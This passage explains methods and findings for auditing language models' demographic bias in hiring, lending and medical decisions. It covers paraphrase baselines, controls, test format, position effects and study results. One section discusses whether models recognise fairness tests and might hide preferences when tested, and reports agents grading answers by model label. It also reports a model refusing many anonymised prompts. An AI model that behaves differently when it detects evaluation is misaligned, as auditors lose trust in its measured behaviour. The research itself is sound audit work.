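Aljohani and colleagues' triage test showed that even a model with a floor of zero can react to an irrelevant edit. To measure this reaction, the tester makes a *baseline edit*, a change that should not change the answer, and compares its effect with that of the cue.

Yang and colleagues compared gender swaps with paraphrases on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, after removing those where gender was medically relevant. In an 8-billion-parameter version of the model DeepSeek-R1, swapping the gendered words changed 14.9 per cent of the answers, and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1 per cent. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so the 14.9 per cent on its own is weak evidence that gender affected the answers. In a 70-billion-parameter version, the gender swap changed 7.4 per cent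 of the answers and the paraphrase 6.0 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.04).

Every edit changes more than one thing. Replacing "he" with "she", for example, changes both the patient's gender and the tokens the model receives. The flip rate measures the model's reaction to all of these changes together.

The baseline edit has to change about as much text as the edit to the cue. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, whether patients could manage at home, paraphrases that altered 5 per cent of the tokens changed 6 per cent of the answers, while those that altered 60 per cent changed 14 per cent. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a heavy paraphrase would therefore understate the effect of the swap, and comparing a long rewrite with a light paraphrase would overstate the effect of the rewrite.

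To match the two, they calculated the share of tokens that each edit changed, then had another model paraphrase the original up to 50 times, until a paraphrase changed the same share to within half a percentage point. In one message, from a patient whose arms hurt after sneezing, the gender swap changed one of 58 tokens, and the matching paraphrase turned a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache". The method found a match for 98 per cent of the gender edits. It usually failed when the edit had rewritten most of the message.

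### Two earlier findings, tested again

Yang and colleagues used these baselines to recheck results published with MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient cases. The original study had reported that language models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Yang's team tested two Llama models on three yes-or-no questions about care, with four edits: swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language. With five measures of change, that made 120 tests. Only 5 were significant after correction, all for colourful language and the smaller model, so neither gender edit had a significant effect.

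In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than rerunning the original prompt did. But in 12 of those 14, it did not change them significantly more than a paraphrase did. The two comparisons used different statistics, so the contrast may be less sharp than it appears.

The other recheck concerned DiscrimEval, the collection of yes-or-no decision scenarios that Tamkin and colleagues published in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). They had found that Claude 2.0 was more likely to answer "yes" for women and racial minorities than for a 60-year-old white man, and less likely to for older people.

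Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 70 of the scenarios with Llama 3.1 70B. Describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Making the person 100 years old lowered the log-odds by 0.72. But none of the 14 contrasts in race, gender and age had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase, in this model or the smaller one.

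### Size and direction

These tests compared only the size of the changes, not their direction, so they don't show that the DiscrimEval shifts were just noise. Suppose a name swap lowers every score by 0.03, while a paraphrase raises half of the scores by 0.03 and lowers the other half by the same amount. The average size of the change is 0.03 in both cases, so a test of size can't distinguish them. The signed average can, because it is −0.03 for the name swap and zero for the paraphrase.

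The 1.00 shift for Black applicants is a signed average. The more the shift varies between scenarios, the more easily chance could produce an average this large. If the standard deviation were 3, for example, the standard error would be 0.36, and the average would be about 2.8 standard errors from zero.

Yang and colleagues tested direction on the professor-or-nurse biographies (Bias in Bios) and found the drop of about 0.5 in the log-odds of "professor" for women. They repeated the test on another 1,724 biographies. For the smaller of their two models, the flip rate was no longer significantly higher than the paraphrase's (p = 0.09), but the directional effect was as strong as before.

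Wording effects cancel in a signed average only if they vary from case to case. Yang and colleagues reran a pain-treatment test on GPT-2 Large, an old model, and found that 5 of 28 comparisons between demographic groups were significant. But paraphrases consistently shifted the probability of refusing treatment in 18 of 28 comparisons, and adding "This patient record has been reviewed" consistently shifted it for all eight groups. Tests that use a single pair of names have the same problem, because any effect peculiar to the name "Jamal" recurs in every application. Using several names and subtracting the signed effect of a baseline edit both help.

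Paraphrases can also make the comparison too strict. A "fairly intense" ache may be a little worse than a "somewhat intense" one, and pain severity should affect medical advice. A longer paraphrase of the same message added a question about whether to "consider this urgent", which the patient had not asked. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such slips inflate the baseline, so a real effect has to be larger to stand out. With only 100 cases in MedPerturb and a threshold of about 0.004 for each test, moderate effects could easily have gone undetected.

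A closer match for a name is another name from the same group, and a closer match for a label is another adjective in the same place. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) tested five models by inserting "White", "Black" or "standing" at the same point in a text. The F1 score, a standard accuracy measure, rose by 0.025 for "White" and 0.102 for "Black", and fell by 0.008 for "standing". The extra word alone can't account for the rise with "Black". Subtracting the "standing" result from both leaves the difference between "Black" and "White" unchanged at 0.077, so a tester who only wants to compare the two groups doesn't need the neutral word.

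### Checking the test itself

A *positive control* is an edit that must change the answer if the test works. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two Llama models changed 87 and 96 per cent of their answers, far more than after a paraphrase. For a *negative control*, an edit that should not change the answer, they made the patient one year older and asked the same question. In the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth was barely significant (p = 0.046).

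The positive control is very easy to pass. A test that detects an 84-point excess over paraphrasing might still miss a 3-point excess. Testers learn much more by planting an artificial gap about as large as the one they care about, as Vohra and Ravikiran did.

Controls can also go wrong. In a small pilot, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, changed 6 of 24 actions. A control with supposedly identical text changed 5, but the text differed slightly because the agent had declined one of the original prompts and the researchers had reissued it with extra wording. Had the text been identical, the 5 changes would make the 6 unremarkable. In two other controls, the patient's eye colour changed 2 actions and an invented nationality changed 1.

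### Matching the comparison to the claim

| Claim | What to compare | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The name changes this applicant's chances | Many runs of both versions of one application | Difference in approval rates |
| The model favours one group's names | Both groups' names, over many applications and several names | Signed gap |
| The model responds to a mention of race | Text with the label, and with a neutral word in its place | Signed shift |
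| The model reacts more to the name than to other wording | The name swap and baseline edits of the same length | Average size of the change |

The second claim matters most to the bank, and it can be true even if rewording a form changes as many decisions as changing the name does. The model would then be unreliable for everyone, and it might still deny one group more loans.

The claim about a single applicant can take many runs to test. If a new name cuts someone's approval probability from 0.80 to 0.50, about 36 runs of each version give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. A cut from 0.60 to 0.57 would take about 4,200 runs of each version for the same chance. A tester can therefore often show that a model disadvantages a group without being able to identify which members of the group lost a loan because of their names.

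## How the format of the test changes the result

The bank's model scores every form, and the bank approves those above a cut-off. A tester of a general-purpose language model has to decide what to ask it for, such as a yes or no answer, a rating of the applicant, a ranking of several applicants or a division of a sum of money among them. Suppose a model would score one form at 0.72 under a White-sounding name and 0.71 under a Black-sounding one.

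| What the tester asks for | White-sounding name | Black-sounding name |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, with a cut-off of 0.60 | Yes | Yes |
| Rating from 1 to 5 (five times the score, rounded) | 4 | 4 |
| Ranking of the two forms | First | Second |
| $10,000, divided in proportion to the scores | $5,035 | $4,965 |

The difference doesn't change the yes-or-no answer or the rating because it is too small to move this form across a boundary. The ranking puts one applicant first, just as it would if the scores were far apart. But if the second applicant also had a higher income, worth 0.05 on the score, swapping the names would not change the ranking. A ranking is therefore most sensitive to names when the applications are otherwise identical.

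Forcing a model to choose between answers can exaggerate a slight preference, as can setting the temperature to zero. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) tested six open models and found that the models' choices tended to show more gender bias than their underlying probabilities did.

A language model also need not work from a single hidden score, so two formats could disagree about which group it favours.

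### Ratings, rankings and money

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tries to explain why audits of the same language models had reached opposite conclusions. In an earlier audit by Nghiem and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B favored women's names when choosing from a group of job candidates, but gave women lower salaries when setting pay for one candidate at a time. The two tasks differed in what the model had to produce and in how many candidates it was shown, so either difference could explain the reversal.

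Lukk wrote appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, and combined them with names associated with four races and two sexes to make 600 requests. Fourteen models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked requests in groups of two, four or five, and divided $10,000 among the requests in each group.

In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower than White ones and Hispanic claimants 0.044 lower, while Black claimants did about as well as White ones. The interval for Hispanic claimants just includes zero, so only Asian claimants clearly went from an advantage to a penalty. Their penalty is small, about one place lost in every fifteen rankings.

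The division of money depended heavily on how obvious the test was. In a *transparent* group, the four appeals were identical except for the names, each of which suggested a different race. In a *disguised* group, each name also came with a different story, such as a lost job or a car accident. Across the disguised groups, each race appeared equally often with each story and in each position, so the effects of the stories cancel out.

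The typical model split the money equally in every transparent group that varied race, but in only 2 per cent of the disguised ones. The average gap between White claimants and claimants of other races was $36 in the transparent groups and $121 in the disguised groups. For gender, the figures were $25 and $102. The average share in a group of four is $2,500, so even the $121 gap is about 5 per cent of a share.

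These are averages of absolute gaps, so they don't show which group lost, and chance inflates them. If the models had no preference but their measured gaps varied by chance with a standard deviation of $100, the average absolute gap would still be about $80. Equal splitting removes this chance variation from the transparent groups along with any bias. Some of the rise from $36 to $121 may therefore be noise, but the figures show that a transparent test can leave almost no gap to measure.

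### A null result and what it excludes

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal between ratings and rankings also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated single applications, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In the main one, the gap between Black and White job applicants differed by 0.01 standard deviations between ratings and rankings, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

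The two studies roughly agree on ratings, though. Job applicants with Black-sounding names scored 0.047 points higher than those with White-sounding names (interval 0.002 to 0.092), about half of Lukk's figure. In lending, the advantage was 0.045 points (interval 0.016 to 0.074). The lending interval implies a p-value of roughly 0.003, which would look convincing in a study with only one comparison. A small advantage in ratings seems more likely than none.

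The studies could conflict on rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran's equivalence test, described earlier, rules out a gap of more than 0.052 places in hiring. But this bound is for Black applicants, and Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants either. The test's margin of 0.067 places came from Lukk's result for Asian claimants. The bound doesn't apply to other groups, or to lending and triage.

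Vohra and Ravikiran's check, which planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings, has a similar limit. Their analysis clearly recovered gaps of 0.25 places or more. It estimated a planted gap of 0.10 at 0.08, but with an interval from −0.07 to 0.22. These results show that the analysis works, but not that it could find a gap as small as the one in dispute.

Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's appeals through their five models. Black claimants again did better in ratings and Asian claimants worse in rankings, by 0.064 places, but neither result was statistically significant. Perhaps something about charity appeals produces the reversal. The instructions also differed, since Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties in rankings and Lukk did not.

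### Position and layout

The first applicant in Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised groups gained 0.11 places on average, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.18. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of any demographic group. The difference between these two effects could be due to chance, so position mattered at least about as much as race or sex, but not provably more.

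A tester who always listed the White-sounding name first could therefore create a false gap of about 0.11 places, more than Lukk's penalty for Asian claimants. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes swapping the order of the candidates as the usual remedy. Every group should appear in every position equally often. This removes the effect from the average, although a real applicant at the bottom of a list would still suffer from it.

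Layout can matter too, at least in multiple-choice tests of bias. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models the same questions in 22 layouts, which varied the option labels and whether the answer or the explanation came first. On questions about sexual orientation, one model's bias score ranged from −0.145 to 0.005, where zero means no bias.

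For a typical model and topic, layout accounted for 55 to 90 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the measure. The only other source of variation was random differences between the five runs of each layout, so layout mattered more than those differences, but its effect could still be small. The percentages also come from quiz questions, whereas rewording the instructions hardly changed the gaps in the name-swap tests described earlier.

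### Why identical candidates tie

When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models four copies of one application under names from four races, the models tied all four every time. The models may have recognised a test of fairness and hidden a preference. Lukk suspects something similar about the equal splits of money, partly because the typical model split the money equally only 3 per cent of the time when the appeals differed in the cause of need instead of the name.

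But the cause of need is a plausible reason to give someone more money, so this comparison doesn't isolate race and sex. Vohra and Ravikiran made a better comparison, with four copies that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models tied all of these too. Equal treatment is the right answer for identical applications, as Lukk acknowledges, and a model could give it with or without a preference. The ties are therefore no evidence of a hidden preference, and hardly any evidence against one.

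Forbidding ties doesn't solve the problem, because the model must then order identical applications by something arbitrary, such as their position. Lukk's models gave tied ranks despite the rule in 6.8 per cent of the transparent groups that varied race, compared with 0.06 per cent of the disguised ones.

Ties between candidates may also depend on their applications matching almost word for word. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman (2026) found that models did not reliably decline to choose between equally qualified candidates, and that they selected candidates from different groups at different rates.

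### Does the model know it is a test?

Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its earlier request and asked what the request was for. In one version of the question, the model chose from five purposes, including a test of fairness or bias. In the other, it answered in its own words.

| What the model had ranked | Chose "fairness test" from the list (%) | Called it a fairness test unprompted (%) |
|---|---|---|
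| Identical applications, names from four races | 100 | 89 |
| Identical applications, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100 | 89 |
| Different applications, names from four races | 70 | 2 |
| Different applications, names from one group | 74 | 5 |

The last row has no contrast between groups, so all of its 74 per cent are false alarms. The list itself probably suggested the answer. No model called a single application a fairness test unprompted, but with the list the rate ranged from 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

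Results from other kinds of test also depend on the question asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. On two sets of work tasks, GPT-5.4 identified at most 5 per cent of the transcripts as tests when asked about the motive behind the conversation, but over 89 per cent of the same transcripts when asked where the conversation came from. Li and colleagues treat direct questions as giving an upper bound on recognition. The rate at which a model mentions a test without being asked is a lower bound, since it may recognise a test and not say so.

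A model's recognition of a test matters to the tester only if it changes the model's decisions, and the evidence that it does is thinner. Gao and Kreiss asked models for the first word that came to mind for a physical trait, and then for the first "gendered pronoun". Mentioning gender in this way, or phrasing the prompt as an instruction, made the models use "he" less and "they" more. However, asking for a pronoun instead of a word changes the task as well as making its purpose more obvious.

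Asking a model to be fair can also change a swap test's result. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had coding agents grade answers labeled with the names of different language models, although one model had written them all. The agents gave higher grades to answers labeled with the names of more capable models. Asking for fair ratings removed the effect in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

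None of this proves that recognition causes the ties. But a transparent comparison of identical applications reveals little either way, so there is still good reason to show the model one application at a time or to disguise the groups.

### Bare prompts and realistic ones

A test can also mislead by leaving out details that a real employer would include. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whether to interview IT candidates, using real résumés with altered names. Every prompt contained one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates was at most about 2 percentage points in four open models.

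The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for one of the open models, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the realistic settings, which included an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

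Meta's page included remarks about diversity, which might have encouraged this. But when Karvonen and Marks deleted those remarks, the gaps stayed about the same size.

Part of the change may come from how many candidates the models accepted. Mistral accepted 87 per cent with the simple prompt and 40 per cent with the realistic one. When a model accepts nearly everyone, few candidates are close enough to rejection for a name to matter. As a rough check, the shift in log-odds that produces an 11-point gap around an acceptance rate of 40 per cent would produce a gap of about 5 points around 87 per cent. The observed gap with the simple prompt was 2 points, so the lower acceptance rate probably explains some, but not all, of the increase in the gap.

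A test can also miss bias if the model rejects too many candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone when told to accept only the top 10 per cent, which left little room for a gap in acceptance rates between groups, so Karvonen and Marks used an older Claude model for that condition.

A model may also have a bias that a particular task doesn't reveal. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports no significant differences in hiring rates between groups, but the models' internal signals for expertise did differ between groups. When the researchers altered these signals, hiring decisions changed. The difference in signals might therefore affect decisions under a stricter standard, but this has to be tested.

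### The college experiment

Removing names from résumés may not remove every cue to a candidate's race. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymised résumés saying that the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. When the prompt included Meta's description, the open models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse.

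A college conveys more than race. Karvonen and Marks chose pairs from the same cities and of broadly similar standing, but they accept that prestige, region and academic focus could still affect the result. Prestige seems an unlikely explanation, since it would probably favour Georgetown and Emory. Morehouse is also a men's college, so it signals sex as well as race. Each group has only two colleges, so the result may be specific to them.

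The researchers' best evidence that race was involved comes from altering the models' internal activity. They recorded a model's activity on a separate set of invented scenarios about Black and White people, then used the average difference between the two groups to find a direction that corresponds to race. While the model read the résumés, they moved its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. The preference for Howard and Morehouse shrank, even though the direction came from scenarios unrelated to these colleges. This makes race a more likely explanation, but the direction could also reflect things correlated with race in the training data, such as social class.

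### Reasoning before the answer

Asking a model for its reasoning can remove a gap, but not reliably. When Karvonen and Marks had the three commercial models write a sentence or two of reasoning before deciding, the gaps under Meta's description disappeared. The gaps returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10 per cent.

When Vohra and Ravikiran turned on reasoning in two models, the advantage for Black job applicants in ratings fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points. The interval for the second figure, −0.071 to 0.088, includes the first, so the drop could be due to chance. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), reasoning made moral judgments more consistent across demographic groups in three of five models and less consistent in none. However, the models' thinking modes ranged from an average of 33 tokens per answer to 2,639.

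Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or sex changed. The model's reasoning never mentioned either, just as the reasons stated for the janitor's loan application left out the cue.

### Training a model to pass

Developers can train a model to give the same response when someone swaps the group words in a prompt. Demir and colleagues did this with a small model, Qwen3-4B. They first trained it in the ordinary way, by rewarding answers that a separate reward model rated highly. This made its answers more helpful but also more dependent on race and sex. Part of the cause was the reward model, which scored the same answer higher for a White user than for a Black user in 69 per cent of comparisons.

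Response Matching, one of several methods tried for reducing bias, penalised the model whenever the two versions of a prompt led to different probabilities for the next word. It did well on tests with fixed answers, such as yes or no. On open-ended questions it did much worse than the best alternative, and the model often inserted short remarks about the user's race or sex. A tester who used only yes-or-no questions would have overestimated how evenly this model treated people.

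When training has directly targeted a model's response to a swap, a swap test still correctly measures whether the decision responds to that swap, but the result is weaker evidence about other cues and formats. Gao and Kreiss make the same complaint about bias tests in general, that developers improve the score on each new test without necessarily reducing bias more widely.

The benefit sometimes extends beyond the trained format. Karvonen and Marks' internal edit used a direction derived from simple invented scenarios, but it also reduced the gaps for real résumés, realistic prompts and college affiliations. The remaining gaps were below 2.5 points in the settings they tested. Testers usually don't know what a developer trained on, and different cues often give different results, so it makes sense to include at least one cue and one format that standard tests rarely use.

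### Choosing the formats

The main test should use the bank's own format, because the claim is about the bank's decisions. If the bank scores one form at a time, the tester should too, using the same instructions, documents, reasoning setting and cut-off. The test's approval rate should also match the bank's. Naming this format as the main test in advance prevents the tester from searching for a format that shows a gap.

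Testing the other formats shows how far the result extends. The most useful ones to test are those the bank might adopt, such as a stricter cut-off, a ranking of several applicants or a version with reasoning turned on. Any ranking should use applications that differ in quality and put each group in each position equally often. Some technical changes probably matter less. When Vohra and Ravikiran had models submit decisions through a software function instead of as text, they found no significant gap either way.

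A finding is stronger if it holds across test formats, and any part that doesn't should be dropped. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), models assessed anonymised résumés with subtle signs of ethnicity, either by comparing them in pairs or by scoring and shortlisting them. In both formats, Chinese and Caucasian candidates ranked highest and Indian and Malay candidates lowest. But Indian candidates came last in the paired comparisons, while Malay women came last in the shortlists, so the broad order is better supported than any claim about which group fares worst.

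If the bank's model shows no gap between names when it scores forms one at a time but a clear gap when it ranks them, the tester has no evidence that the bank's present decisions depend on names. But the bank has a good reason not to start using that model to rank applicants.

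## What tests of language models have found

In recent hiring tests, most language models treat Black and White candidates nearly alike, and any gap usually favours the Black-sounding name. Field experiments on employers found a gap favouring White-sounding names. Results for women and men vary more from test to test, partly because the tests use different jobs.

### Black and White names in hiring

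Gao and colleagues built their version of the Kline experiment from 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs, with four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. They tested fourteen models from eight developers, released between May 2023 and April 2026, on whether to offer each candidate a phone interview, with temperature set to zero. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, accepted only the candidate with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. This gap of 2.12 percentage points (interval 1.82 to 2.43) is almost the same as the 2.1 points Kline and colleagues found among employers.

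None of the other thirteen models significantly favoured White-sounding names. In the table, a positive gap means the model favoured White-sounding names over Black-sounding ones, and a negative gap means the opposite.

| Model | Gap (points) | Significant after correction for 14 tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.16 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | No |
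| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.40 | No |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.61 | Yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | Yes |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 | Yes |

The remaining two, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-oss-120b, showed no significant gap either.

Llama 3.1 8B has the largest gap partly because changing the name altered its decisions so often. It had 3,643 discordant pairs, compared with 547 for Gemma 4 31B. Calculations from the gaps show that about 60 per cent of Llama's discordant pairs favoured the Black-sounding name, slightly less than Gemma's 65 per cent or so.

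Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training methods first pushed models past neutrality and then back towards it. OpenAI's models fit this account, with gaps of +2.12 in 2023, −0.61 in 2024 and −0.14 in 2026. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*. They also blame alignment, the training that shapes how a model behaves towards users. But the release date can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B came out only four months apart and had gaps of −3.01 and −0.16.

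A more serious problem is that GPT-3.5 is the only model from 2023 in the comparison. Other early tests disagreed with it and with one another:

- Gaebler and colleagues' eight models generally gave higher scores to minority names.
- Veldanda and colleagues found no detectable bias by race or gender in 2023, although Gao and colleagues object that the résumés in that study differed in more than the name.
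- An and colleagues tested five leading models, as VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, put the sample at about 361,000 résumés and report that the gaps ran in different directions.
- Salinas, Haim and Nyarko asked for advice instead of hiring decisions. Across 42 prompt templates, names associated with Black women received the least favourable advice.

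So it would be wrong to say that models of that period generally copied employers' discrimination. One of them did in one test.

The evidence for later models is more consistent. Karvonen and Marks found gaps in favour of Black candidates of up to 12 points with realistic prompts, so the results from Gao and colleagues' short prompt may understate the gaps in practice. But the pattern doesn't extend to every minority. Asian claimants did slightly worse in Lukk's rankings, and Indian and Malay candidates came last in *Small Changes, Big Impact*.

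### Women and men in hiring

Gao and colleagues also compared men's and women's names, testing each of thirteen models on 48,048 pairs. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, with 1,750 discordant pairs favouring men and 827 favouring women. Ten of the other twelve models favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, although the smallest of these gaps disappears after correction. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no gap.

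According to Gao and colleagues, models that favour Black-sounding names also tend to favour women, which might point to a common cause in training. Claude 3 Haiku doesn't fit this pattern well, because it had the largest gap in favour of women but no significant gap by race.

Other tests also find an advantage for women. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models choose between a man's and a woman's CV, and nearly all preferred the women. According to a Manhattan Institute report, the models came closer to parity when they assessed one CV at a time. Choosing between two CVs therefore explains part of the advantage, but Gao and colleagues' models saw one candidate at a time and still favoured women.

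*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in Japanese. Each of 60 real résumés was put into the standard Japanese format and given twelve men's and twelve women's first names with the same surname, and the models scored every version from 1 to 10. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average (interval 0.12 to 0.20). GPT-4o had the largest effect relative to the spread of its differences, and Llama 3.3 70B was the only model without a significant effect. A difference this small would rarely matter unless many candidates were close to the cut-off.

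### Gaps that depend on the occupation

*Automating inequality?*, which researchers at Bocconi University published in PNAS in November 2026, found in a preregistered experiment that an advantage for women in some jobs cancelled out a disadvantage in others. Elass (2024) had set out the plan for the experiment in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. Models would both write and screen CVs, and the prompt would describe the job seeker as a woman, as a man, or without mentioning gender.

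Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that the main experiment produced 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations. That is 60 per occupation from each of six models. Antipov's *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (2026), a Russian news report, lists the models as Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

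Women's résumés scored about 2.7 per cent lower than men's in occupations where women hold at most 10 per cent of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where women hold more than 80 per cent. The average gap over all occupations was close to zero. In the occupations with the fewest women, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass a simulated first round of screening.

The pay advice did not balance out in the same way. When the prompt stated the candidate's gender, the models recommended 1.6 per cent less for women on average, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with the largest real pay gaps, the difference reached about $186. When names signalled gender instead, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, while GPT-5.4 recommended more.

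In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert reactions, Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School suggests that this cancelling explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. It can explain why some tests found no average gap, but it could explain a gap like the one Gao and colleagues found only if their postings also leaned towards jobs that women usually do. This is possible, because they selected postings by words such as "assistant" and "coordinator". They could check by using the job titles they have to calculate the gap separately for each occupation.

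Other evidence on occupations is mixed. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) had a model score more than 14,000 invented Mexican CVs, then switched the name and stated gender. Women applying to be truck drivers scored higher when presented as men, and men applying to be nurses or primary school teachers scored higher when presented as women. But in the Japanese test, women had an advantage in all four roles, smallest for nurses and largest for secretaries. The advantage was also slightly larger in finance than in healthcare, although Hoffstedde and colleagues chose these sectors to represent opposite ends of the range in women's share of jobs.

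### When a model also writes the résumé

The Bocconi experiment can separate gender's effect on how a model writes a résumé from its effect on how a model scores one. The résumés written for women more often stressed friendliness and a willingness to help colleagues or take on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion. In scoring, changing only the stated gender on the same résumé could change its score. Swapping names on finished résumés would detect only the scoring effect.

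Even after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier trained on the remaining text identified the intended gender 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance if the two genders are equally common. Removing names therefore won't make such résumés anonymous, although this result alone doesn't show that a screening model uses the same clues.

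In the Japanese test, removing names eliminated nearly all of the advantage for women, and Hoffstedde and colleagues conclude that gender influences the model mainly through the name. But the two versions of each résumé differed only in the name, so this result was almost inevitable, and employers can't infer from it whether hiding names would work on real applications. Removing names also led GPT-4o to refuse to answer 42 per cent of the altered prompts.

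Earlier research on ChatGPT covered 54 occupations and nearly 17,300 résumés for each gender, according to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*. When the name was a woman's, ChatGPT wrote a younger and less experienced candidate, then gave the résumé a lower score. Stanford University (2025) reports that older men received higher ratings. ChatGPT had introduced the difference in experience when it wrote the résumés, so giving a lower score for less experience isn't necessarily biased screening.

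Telling the models to be neutral changed little in either the Bocconi or the Japanese experiment. Telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 per cent in the Bocconi experiment, whatever the job. Supplying details of the candidate's education and experience reduced the differences in the résumés the model wrote, presumably because it had less to invent, but the bias in scoring remained.

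### Systems that match résumés to adverts

Many recruitment systems convert the résumé and the job advert into lists of numbers called embeddings and rank candidates by how similar the lists are, rather than prompting a model to assess each candidate. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) ran an early audit of this design in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. According to Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, the audit found many of the gender and race gaps known from older hiring software.

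Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, tested a similar system with 100 invented candidates and five jobs. They added signals of sex, age, place of residence, language or disability. The changes in score stayed within the limits they had set, but two measures based on the ranking gave borderline warnings. One of those warnings was for the neutral version, which had no added signal, so a response to a protected attribute can't have caused it.

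### Lending and agents

Morla and colleagues used the same design for hiring, lending and medical triage. They wrote short profiles with no demographic content and added names from six groups: Black, Hispanic and White men and women. Three Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B made 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026. The lending and triage results are complete only for Haiku and Llama.

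The paper's title is a question about whether agents discriminate "when they act", but every decision came from a single call to a model. One version of the instructions asked for an immediate decision, another for reasoning first, and another for an imagined debate between an advocate and a sceptic. A fourth let the model request more information, which it never received. Gaps did not grow steadily as the instructions became more elaborate. The test provides little evidence about agents that carry out a task in several steps, where an early bias could affect every later step.

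Their check found that the names were almost always read as the intended race. However, the social class the names conveyed was closely correlated with race, so any gap could be a response to class, as with Bria and Tamika.

An early draft of the study reported a large disparity that came from a mistake in the analysis. For each profile, Morla and colleagues had taken the highest of the six groups' scores minus the lowest, and compared it with the typical difference between two runs of the same input. The result was about 2.4 times the noise. But six random numbers usually spread further apart than two. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

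expected difference between two runs = 1.128σ

expected range of six runs = 2.534σ

and the ratio is 2.25 for a model that ignores names completely. The apparent disparity was almost entirely this ratio. Any audit that compares several groups at once needs a noise estimate for the same number of groups.

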